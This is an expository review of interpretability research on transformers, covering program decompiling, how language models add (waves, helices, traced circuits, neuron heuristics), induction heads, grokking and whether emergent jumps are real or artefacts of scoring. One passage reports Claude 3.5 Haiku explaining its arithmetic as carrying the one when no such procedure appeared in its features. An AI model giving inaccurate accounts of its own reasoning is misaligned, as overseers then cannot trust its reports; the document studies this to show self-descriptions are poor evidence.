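The first step is to rewrite the whole network as a program that gives the same outputs. Each route through the network becomes a variable, and a first-layer QK circuit becomes four tables, which cover every combination of tokens and positions. The translation is exact if each layer normalisation can be replaced by a linear operation. But the program grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it is no easier to understand than the weights.

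The second step removes everything that has little effect on the output. Where possible, it also replaces the remaining tables and MLPs with simple operations from a library, such as "attend to the same token". Huang and colleagues accept the result if, on at least 90 per cent of inputs, it makes the same predictions as the network at every position that counted in training.

For networks that generalised to longer inputs, this often produced short, readable programs. Some found the most common symbol by tallying all the symbols, and others checked brackets by counting them. These programs come from the weights of trained networks, so they are more direct evidence than Zhou and colleagues had for their suggestion that transformers learn short programs.

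The 90 per cent threshold means that a program could disagree with the network on one input in ten, and these could be the rare inputs that reveal a different algorithm. The simplification also relies on ablation, so it has some of the same weaknesses. But a researcher can use the program, unlike a list of important parts, to predict which inputs should cause errors, and then test whether the network fails on them.

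Decompiling failed for networks that did not generalise to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that these networks use more entangled mechanisms that don't resemble programs. The method may also be unsuited to them. The linear replacement for layer normalisation tended to work in the networks that generalised, but its failure in the others could prevent decompiling even if they had learned a fairly simple algorithm.

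## How large language models add

Unlike modular sums, ordinary sums don't wrap round, and in decimal notation a carry can travel from column to column. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) examines an intermediate case, a one-layer transformer with three attention heads that adds five-digit numbers, with each digit as a separate token. The network writes its answer from left to right, so it can't start with the units as children learn to do. It trained on about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, too few for it to have memorised the answers.

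### Three columns at a time

For most digits of the answer, the heads use three neighbouring columns. For the thousands digit, one head adds the two thousands digits and ignores any carry. Another checks whether the hundreds column adds up to ten or more, exactly nine, or less. Nine is a separate case because a column that adds up to nine produces no carry of its own but passes on any carry it receives. The last head checks whether the tens column produces a carry.

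These checks have 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations of results. Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP stores the right digit for each combination, but they did not test this. When they replaced the output of the digit-adding head with its average, the loss on sums without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. This is good evidence for the digit-adding head's role, but little evidence about the other two, which aren't needed when there are no carries.

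The algorithm can fail when a carry has to pass through more than one column. The network handles sums like 45 + 55 well, where the units produce a carry, the tens add up to nine and pass it on, and the hundreds digit becomes 1. In 445 + 555, the carry has to pass through two columns that each add up to nine. When the network predicts the thousands digit, its heads attend to the hundreds and the tens but not to the units, where the carry starts. Following the published algorithm literally therefore gives 0 instead of 1,000.

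Quirke and Barez predicted this weakness from their analysis and then found high loss on exactly these sums. This supports their account more strongly than the ablations do. The weakness remained even though they had added sums of this kind to the training data. Random testing could easily miss it, because a carry passes through two or more columns in only about one in 75 random five-digit sums. A second network, with a different seed and optimiser, had the same weakness.

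### Fast and slow waves

This account doesn't involve waves, which are of little use to a network that handles one digit at a time. The language models in the studies below, however, receive numbers up to several hundred as single tokens.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, worked mainly with GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights. They trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7 per cent of unseen questions correctly. To see how the answer developed from layer to layer, they converted the residual stream into logits after every layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer with the highest logit was rarely right but often within 10 of the right one.

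The logits contained strong waves that repeat every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 numbers, along with much slower ones. For 15 + 93, the wave with period 2 peaks at even numbers, the one with period 10 peaks at numbers that end in 8, and the slow waves peak near 108. Adding the five strongest waves is enough to pick out 108.

Zhou and colleagues then removed either the slow waves (periods longer than about ten) or the fast ones from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLPs, or both. The table shows the accuracy after each removal.

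| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's mistakes also fit the proposed roles. Without slow waves in the MLPs, it was often off by 10, 50 or 100, which left the last digit correct. Without fast waves in the attention layers, its errors were smaller than 6.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly determines its last digit. The division looks less clean in the last column of the table. Removing the fast waves from the MLPs barely lowers accuracy by itself, but it lowers accuracy by 51 points once attention has lost its own fast waves. Each part can apparently do some of what the other does.

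In these models, the fast waves come from pre-training on text. GPT-2-XL's number embeddings already contain them, whereas the same architecture trained on addition alone, from random weights, developed none and reached only 94.4 per cent accuracy. The smaller GPT-2 reached 54 per cent when trained from scratch. With the pre-trained embeddings held fixed and all other weights starting out random, it reached 100 per cent with all five seeds. Toy networks develop waves for modular addition without seeing text, so pre-training isn't the only possible source.

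GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, and Phi-2, with 2.7 billion, showed similar waves when given four worked examples, without extra training on addition. The researchers could not look inside GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but every wrong answer those two models gave was off by a multiple of ten. This is weak evidence of waves, since adding column by column and making a mistake in the tens column produces the same kind of error.

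### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without any further training. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models' accuracies were 80.5, 77.2 and 98 per cent. The researchers describe the vector for a number $a$ as a mixture of nine quantities:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100.$$

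A cosine and sine together trace a circle, and the steadily growing $a$ stretches the circle into a helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers ran it on a sum and replaced the first number's vector with the one the helix formula gives for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the new correct answer by 7.21. Inserting the model's own vector for the new number raised it by 8.34, so the helix reproduced about 86 per cent of the effect. A polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect.

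The vectors contain more than the helix. When the task was dividing by 5 and rounding down, multiplying by 1.5, or solving $x - a = 0$, the helix did worse than the nine directions in which the vectors vary most.

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, addition works roughly as follows. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and later MLPs turn it into logits. About 1 per cent of the neurons, 4,587 in total, are enough for the model to answer 80 per cent of the prompts. Replacing each of these neurons' inputs with a fit made of straight lines and waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ preserved about 75 per cent of the performance.

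Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, the method that Nanda and colleagues found for addition modulo 113. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the helices for $a$ and $b$ into the helix for $a+b$, which is where the Clock would multiply waves. The Pizza algorithm also ends with waves in $a+b$, so the $a+b$ helix is good evidence that GPT-J adds with periodic quantities but much weaker evidence that it uses the Clock's trigonometry.

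### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced a single sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, using a method described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of up to 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name. For a given prompt, the researchers can calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers the activity of the others.

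To see what a feature does in addition, they plotted its activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. A feature that responds to the size of the sum shows up as a diagonal band, and one that responds to last digits as a regular grid. For "calc: 36+59=", they found these steps:

1. At each number, some features respond to its last digit, some to its rough size and some to the exact number.
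2. At "=", one feature responds when the sum involves a number that ends in 9, and another when it involves a number near 57.
3. Features that work like entries in an addition table combine the two numbers. One responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Another responds to a number near 36 plus a number near 60.
4. The first of these activates a feature for sums that end in 5, and the second a feature for sums near 92.
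5. These two results, together with a path of intermediate precision, raise the logit of 95.

The estimate in step 4 is off by 3, but this doesn't change the answer. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate between 90 and 100 leads to 95.

The table-like features in step 3 are necessary because no feature can recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. A feature's input is a contribution $f(a)$ from the first number plus a contribution $g(b)$ from the second, and it becomes active above some threshold. Suppose one feature responded to every sum that makes 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Rearranging the terms gives

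$$[f(1)+g(4)] + [f(2)+g(3)] = [f(1)+g(3)] + [f(2)+g(4)].$$

If both brackets on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4, so the network needs an intermediate layer.

Ameisen and colleagues checked the paths by intervening in the model. When they reversed the activity of the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path collapsed but the size estimate barely changed, and the model answered 98. Reversing the features for rough size did not affect the last-digit path. When they reversed the features for "ends in 9", the model answered 91. Doubling the other number's last digit would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but it would predict 92 rather than 91 in the second case. The experiments confirm that the paths are largely separate, but not that every feature does exactly what its label suggests.

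### Reuse and a false explanation

The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 also responds to text that contains no sum. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that it was active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The journal's "volume 0" would fall in 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the model's predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The model evidently reuses the same piece of arithmetic wherever the context requires it, which a memorised list of sums would not allow.

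When asked how it got 95, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers found no such procedure in the features active for that answer. They point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add separately. A model's description of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it adds.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how the model recognises that the journal reference requires addition.

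### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models have no single algorithm for arithmetic. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on the four basic operations, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, the model they examined most closely, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. When every other component was fixed at its average, this circuit preserved 96 per cent of the right answer's logit, measured relative to the largest logit.

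Within these MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, do most of the arithmetic. Each tends to follow a simple rule. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a particular remainder after division by a given number. The researchers matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one such rule, but their criterion was lenient. It required only a 60 per cent overlap between the prompts that activated a neuron most strongly and the prompts that fit the rule.

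They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On prompts to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent, more than on other prompts. No single rule is essential, because several others also support each answer. Switching off neurons from all the rules that applied to a prompt reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number from unrelated rules.

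Prompts the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than prompts it got right, so the errors don't seem to come from too few rules applying. On the prompts it got wrong, the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was a little weaker, which suggests that the rules themselves are unreliable.

Nikankin and colleagues also examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training. They found that the rules accumulated gradually, with no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method in the way that a general solution replaces memorisation in grokking. But the earliest copy they examined was already good at arithmetic, so the rules could have replaced another method before then.

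### Different descriptions of the same neurons

The percentages reported in these studies measure different things, so they can't settle which account explains the most.

| Study | Main model | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, trained further on addition | Remove fast waves everywhere | Accuracy falls from 99.7% to 27.1% |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | Replace a number's vector with its helix | 86% of the full effect on the logit |
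| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B | Keep only the arithmetic circuit | 96% of the relative logit |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Reverse the "ends in 6" features | Answer changes from 95 to 98 |

The helix study and the heuristics study both include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models do not explain their disagreement. Their methods differ more. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how the models represent numbers and asked what calculation would suit that representation, while Nikankin and colleagues sorted individual neurons by the sums that activate them.

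Much of the evidence fits both descriptions. For example, a neuron that is active whenever the result is even follows both a simple rule and a wave in $a+b$ with period 2. Ameisen and colleagues describe their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the helix calculation, and also recognise many of Nikankin and colleagues' rules among them. As in the dispute over permutations, ablation can't distinguish the two accounts when mostly the same neurons matter in both.

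Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons carry out one calculation or many loosely related ones. Some evidence supports the second view. Ameisen and colleagues found important features that no wave describes, such as one for numbers that begin with 9, and found that almost no feature represents the complete answer until the very last layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods a model uses at once, and found that the $a+b$ helix mattered less in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of their three models. But "heuristics" is a misleading word for rules as exact as the one for last digits, which the model applies to journal references as well as sums.

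How a model adds may also depend on how it splits up numbers. Gemma-2-9B reads one digit at a time, so it has to combine columns as Quirke and Barez's small network does. Kantamneni and Tegmark, like Nikankin and colleagues, expect such models to need other methods. All of these results also come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and far more capable models have since appeared. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) continues work on the heuristics account, using problems written as symbols, text and code, and *The Shape of Addition* (2026) continues work on the geometry of number representations.

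### Decimal waves without a single formula

Language models also have periodic features like those in the toy networks, but with different periods. The toy networks' frequencies vary with the random seed, while periods of 2, 5 and 10 recur across language models, as one would expect if they come from text written in decimal notation.

Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 all repeat every ten numbers, so no combination of them can distinguish 95 from 85 or 105. A single frequency modulo 113 can distinguish all the answers, so the modular networks didn't need a separate estimate of size. Language models do need one, and it appears as slow waves in GPT-2-XL, as the straight-line part and the period of 100 in GPT-J, and as the "near 92" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

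The small modular network's single, clean algorithm did not carry over to GPT-J. Five coefficients were enough to closely fit the modular network's logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark's fit for GPT-J uses 27 adjustable numbers for each of 4,587 neurons and preserves about three quarters of the model's performance. Unmodified GPT-J already gets a fifth of two-digit sums wrong.

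## What toy results can show about large models

Arithmetic is only one test of whether toy results carry over to large models. The general argument that they do assumes that networks trained on similar tasks converge on shared mechanisms, that small networks are simple enough for researchers to find those mechanisms, and that large networks learn through the same training dynamics as small ones, including long plateaus and sudden jumps. If any of these assumptions is false, a sound result about a toy transformer may not apply to a language model.

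### A mechanism that recurs

The toy experiments suggest that networks trained on the same task converge on a family of solutions more than on a single one. The random seed changed which frequencies the addition networks used and which of two algorithms the two-layer sorting networks learned. Analyzing one network therefore shows a solution that is possible, but another network may have learned a different one.

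Induction heads are the best example of a mechanism that recurs across sizes. Elhage and colleagues found them in two-layer language models without MLPs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then looked for them in 34 transformers of many sizes. An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a text, the head raises the logit of "Dursley" when "Mrs" appears again. In an ordinary transformer this takes two heads in different layers:

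1. The earlier head adds information about the previous token to every position, so the vector at "Dursley" also records that "Mrs" came just before it.
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head attends to the position that followed the first "Mrs" and copies the token there to the output.

The rule also works on random tokens, so it is an algorithm rather than a stored list of common phrases. One-layer models never formed induction heads, because the second step depends on the result of the first.

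Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict later tokens better by using earlier ones. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of it. They did not run this test on their largest models, where they describe the evidence as correlational. Millière and Buckner use a standard from the philosophy of science under which one thing causes another only if intervening on the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. By that standard, the claim about large models remains unproven.

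*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites a study by Yin and Steinhardt in which heads other than induction heads were responsible when models learned a task from a few examples in the prompt. Research on small models correctly showed that induction heads exist, but it was a less reliable guide to how much of a large model's behaviour these heads explain.

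### The best-known jump in language-model training

Induction heads form abruptly. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. This difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens into training, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the training loss had a visible bump. For large models, this happened within the first 1 or 2 per cent of training.

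The models' predictions changed as expected. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, they got better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same point in training, but this does not show that one causes the other. Models might learn at that point to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at once. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. This is good evidence that in-context learning needs something like an induction head. The evidence is weaker for large models,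 where the change made less difference and the researchers had only about 15 snapshots of training.

They call the event a phase change and compare it to melting ice, but they did not test whether it is a phase transition in the strict senses.

Aoyama and colleagues found that two training settings are enough to estimate when it happens. If each update uses $B$ sequences of $C$ tokens, induction heads form after about

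$$U \approx \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

updates. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives only about 390 updates, but these contain about 820 million tokens. The correlation between predicted and observed numbers of tokens was 0.986. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion weights, made no significant difference, which may be why Olsson and colleagues saw models of different sizes change in the same window.

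In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) simplified both the task and the transformer enough to prove that training stays within 19 dimensions of weight space. In experiments, only three of these dimensions accounted for the formation of an induction head. Within those three, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length.

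If time is measured in training updates, the two laws conflict, because longer contexts make induction heads form later in the toy task but earlier on real text. Aoyama and colleagues suggest this may be because longer passages of natural text contain more repeated pairs of tokens, and so more examples of the pattern, while a longer context in a toy task may only add more items to search through. The toy model may describe the mechanism correctly and still be wrong about how a training setting affects when it forms.

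### Stages in small and larger language models

Some researchers look for stages in language-model training using the LLC, the measure of complexity based on the volume of nearby solutions. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights and no MLPs. They placed stage boundaries wherever the LLC briefly levelled off, which gave five stages.

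The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then common longer phrases. The heads that supply information about the previous token formed next, followed by the induction heads. Independent runs went through similar stages. The LLC is computed from the loss, without using any knowledge of induction heads, so it is encouraging that most of the stage boundaries it gave matched changes the researchers could interpret.

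Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, used the method in a more exploratory way on the same model. For each of its 16 attention heads, they measured how small changes to the head's weights affect the prediction of a particular token in context, relative to predictions in general. They then mapped the tokens so that those with similar measurements across the heads lay close together. Induction patterns separated from other tokens as the circuit formed, and the map also showed a group of spacing tokens that earlier studies of the model had missed. The overall layout was similar across four seeds. However, a map of this kind distorts some distances, and a single direction explained about 95 per cent of the variation at the end of training, so the finer structure depends on the remaining 5 per cent or so.

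These results don't establish that the LLC would reveal stages in a large model. Hoogland and colleagues expect larger models to change more gradually, and they say the link between Bayesian learning and ordinary training, which motivates their method, is still poorly understood.

The behaviour of larger models does follow a similar course during training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) measured how strongly Pythia language models of several sizes prefer the correct form of a word. The preference was flat at first, began to rise before 100 million tokens, and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion, with correct forms favoured by a factor of about 30 to 35. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) makes the broader claim in its title. But the rise spans at least a tenfold increase in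 training data, so it is hardly a jump, and similar curves don't show that the models use similar mechanisms.

### Jumps that come from the metric

Much of the interest in sudden change comes from tasks on which small language models score near zero and larger ones suddenly do well. Researchers call this an emergent ability. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most such jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

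Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$.

| Probability of each digit being right | Average number of wrong digits | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |

The middle column falls steadily, while the last one starts low and then rises sharply. Small test sets make this rise look even more sudden. At $p = 0.25$, only about one answer in a thousand is right, so a model would probably score zero on a 100-question test.

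Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication with models from the GPT-3 family. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong digits instead of by accuracy, the jump became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities.

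The objection is strong for those cases, but it doesn't show that every jump is an artefact. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* notes that Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some discontinuities might be real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, during training. Performance began to improve once the pre-training loss fell below a certain value, and this turning point remained when the researchers measured the probability of the right choice instead of accuracy. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, also concludes that some discontinuities persist, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

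Schaeffer and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, while most toy experiments follow one network through training. Their reasoning about scoring still applies to some toy results. Gatmiry and colleagues' two-stage sorting networks sorted almost no complete lists without their second attention layer, but most could still find the next number when it was adjacent. The all-or-nothing score did not measure this ability. The length of a grokking delay also depends on the chosen accuracy threshold.

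The objection doesn't explain grokking. An answer in modular addition is a single token, so errors can't compound, and the test loss, which is a continuous measure, also falls late. The objection also doesn't explain the induction-head jump, which appears in the loss and in the heads' attention patterns. Accuracy on repeated sequences rose slightly later than these, as Aoyama and colleagues point out, because accuracy doesn't change when the correct token moves from last place to second.

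Both Schaeffer and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues found gradual progress behind a sudden jump, but they used different methods. Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the network's logits, while Schaeffer and colleagues kept the outputs fixed and only changed how they scored them. Rescoring the outputs would not have revealed the growing wave algorithm while the test loss was still high.

### Thousands of passes or one

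Nanda and colleagues trained their main network on the same set of about 3,830 sums 40,000 times, whereas a large language model typically sees most of its training text about once. Ordinary grokking requires a training set that the network can fit long before it generalises, and it's not obvious what would serve as that set when nearly every batch is new.

Barak and colleagues' parity networks improved abruptly even though every step used fresh examples, so sudden change doesn't require repetition. Such experiments resemble pre-training more closely than the famous grokking runs, which reuse their training examples. But even a single pass through pre-training text involves some repetition, because many documents contain the same facts and phrases.

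*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied grokking on a task closer to language, using facts instead of sums. An eight-layer transformer learned 40,000 invented facts of the form "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". It also trained on some conclusions that combine two facts, such as the year Barack's wife was born, and was tested on others it had not seen.

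After about 14,000 steps, the network fitted its training data but got at most 9.2 per cent of the new conclusions right. It got almost all of them right after about 50 times as many steps, or roughly 1,100 passes through the training set. But even after 2 million steps, it had not learned to combine facts that had appeared only on their own in training.

The network's internal workings explain both results. Its lower layers retrieve the first fact, which identifies the linking person (here Michelle), and its upper layers then retrieve the second. Training does not push the network to store a fact in the upper layers unless that fact has served as a second step. On another task, comparing the attributes of two entities, the network did generalise to facts that had appeared in training only on their own.

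Wang, Yue and colleagues attribute the delay to circuit efficiency, as Varma and colleagues did for addition. In the main run, a memorising network must store about 314,000 facts and conclusions, while the two-step method needs at most 80,000 entries. Adding more conclusions per fact widened this gap and shortened the delay. With 18 conclusions per fact, the network reached 96.7 per cent accuracy before it had finished fitting the training data. Enlarging the dataset without changing the ratio of conclusions to facts did not shorten the delay, so the researchers conclude that the distribution of the data matters, not its size.

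This need not contradict Varma and colleagues' finding of a critical dataset size. A modular addition table has a fixed set of numbers, so every extra example follows from the same underlying facts. In Wang, Yue and colleagues' task, a larger dataset also adds new facts to memorise.

He, Zhang and colleagues (*Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, 2026) used similar data to train a transformer that reuses the same weights at different depths, so that a fact stored once is available for both steps. The network learned to combine facts it had seen only separately, as the earlier explanation suggests, but only after about a million training steps. When the researchers added training questions that used each of these facts in both positions, the network reached the same kind of solution within 300,000 training steps. They conclude that grokking connects memorised facts to a route that already exists, and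 that enough varied data makes the long training unnecessary.

In a third version, the extra questions used these facts only in the second position. Accuracy again rose late, but the linking person did not appear in the middle layers. The researchers call this "fake grokking". It shows that models with similar grokking curves may not share a mechanism.

After further training on 2,000 new facts, even the networks with the intended mechanism could use a new fact in the first step but not in the second. He, Zhang and colleagues tested only networks with shared weights, and they mostly traced the reasoning by converting intermediate vectors into tokens. Like a probe, that method can't show that the network uses the information it decodes.

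### Looking for grokking in pre-training

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for the same pattern in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They took ten snapshots of the model during training and counted a text as memorised once its loss became and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they briefly trained each snapshot to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

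They report many local cases of grokking but no moment when the whole model grokked. In each local case, the loss on one group of texts levelled off, and scores on related test questions rose later. The delay was longer for texts that took longer to memorise.

This is weaker evidence than the word "grokking" suggests. Li and colleagues grouped together test questions that the model began to answer consistently correctly at about the same snapshot, so a sharp rise in a group's score is partly a result of how they chose the questions. They also acknowledge that in near single-pass training the loss on a text can level off before the model has seen it. A low loss then reflects what the model learned from other texts, which would count as generalisation in the toy experiments. Their results show that different abilities improve at different times, some after the loss on related text has stopped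 falling, but not that a memorised solution gives way to a general one, as it does in modular addition.

In each layer, OLMoE sends a token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, similar texts increasingly took similar routes through the experts. The difference between routes correlated with test accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98. With at most ten snapshots, any two quantities that change steadily in training will correlate strongly, so these correlations are weak evidence of causation.

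### What critics say and what toy models are good for

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, judges interpretability by whether it produces tools that help engineers find and fix faults in real systems. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, he found few such tools. He argues that toy successes depend on tasks simple enough for a person to think of the right mechanism, and that forming this hypothesis is the step least likely to scale to large models.

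The history of modular addition partly supports him. Nobody predicted the wave algorithm, so the task was less transparent than the objection implies, but a person still had to recognise the algorithm.

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible. They proposed starting from safety problems in realistic models, checking progress on tasks with measurable results, and trying simple methods first. This is a judgement about how to spend research time and does not invalidate the findings about toy networks, but it matters because Nanda had led the best-known reverse-engineering of a toy transformer.

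One argument for toy models is that researchers can use them to test methods for explaining networks. The permutation networks, for example, were small enough for stricter checks to expose gaps in explanations that had passed the usual ablations. As with compiled networks, a method's failure on a toy model is more informative than its success.

Toy models also supply hypotheses about large ones. Researchers looked for induction heads and waves in large models because they had seen them in small ones. Each hypothesis still needs testing at full size, because the result may differ. Copy suppression, for example, makes a sorting network's predictions more confident but GPT-2's less confident.

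Toy results are most secure as counterexamples, because a single small network can disprove a claim about neural networks in general. Power and colleagues showed that further training can be useful even when the loss on unseen data is rising. Others showed that grokking can happen without weight decay, and Gatmiry and colleagues found a task on which networks that used fewer attention layers generalised worse. These results need no extrapolation, but they don't show how often such exceptions occur in large models.

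### Forecasting new capabilities

Olsson and colleagues argue that sudden change is worth studying for safety because dangerous abilities could also appear abruptly, and a developer would want a warning. Progress measures seemed promising because they showed a capability forming before the network could use it.

If the metric objection is right and a jump comes from an all-or-nothing score, developers can track the underlying smooth quantity and extrapolate it. The jump could still be harmful, because some tasks really are all-or-nothing, and on those tasks gradual improvement can produce a real change in what the model can do. If a task has 20 steps and every one must succeed, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the task in about 1 per cent of attempts. With 95 per cent accuracy on each step, it completes 36 per cent, and with 99 per cent accuracy, 82 per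 cent.

To extrapolate, researchers must know which task to measure and have enough test questions to detect very low success rates. A threshold in pre-training loss could also help, but they can locate it only after a model has crossed it.

An internal progress measure would be most useful when outside tests show no progress, but the evidence is weakest for that case. Computing restricted and excluded loss requires knowing the algorithm the network ends up learning. Li and colleagues computed their correlations only from snapshots taken after accuracy began its sustained rise, so their measure tracked the improvement but did not predict it. On small networks, where false alarms are easier to count, Howe found no forecaster that kept the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent on algorithmic tasks.

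The formula for when induction heads form comes closest to a forecast in language models, since it estimates the time from settings known before training starts. But Aoyama and colleagues fitted it to completed runs, and it uses no measurements from inside the model. It also covers only an event that researchers already expect, so someone who had never seen an induction head could not have used it to predict that one would form.

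No published result appears to show a progress measure predicting a jump in a large language model's capability before it happened. In a convincing test, researchers would name the capability and the expected time of the jump in advance, and would also count false alarms.
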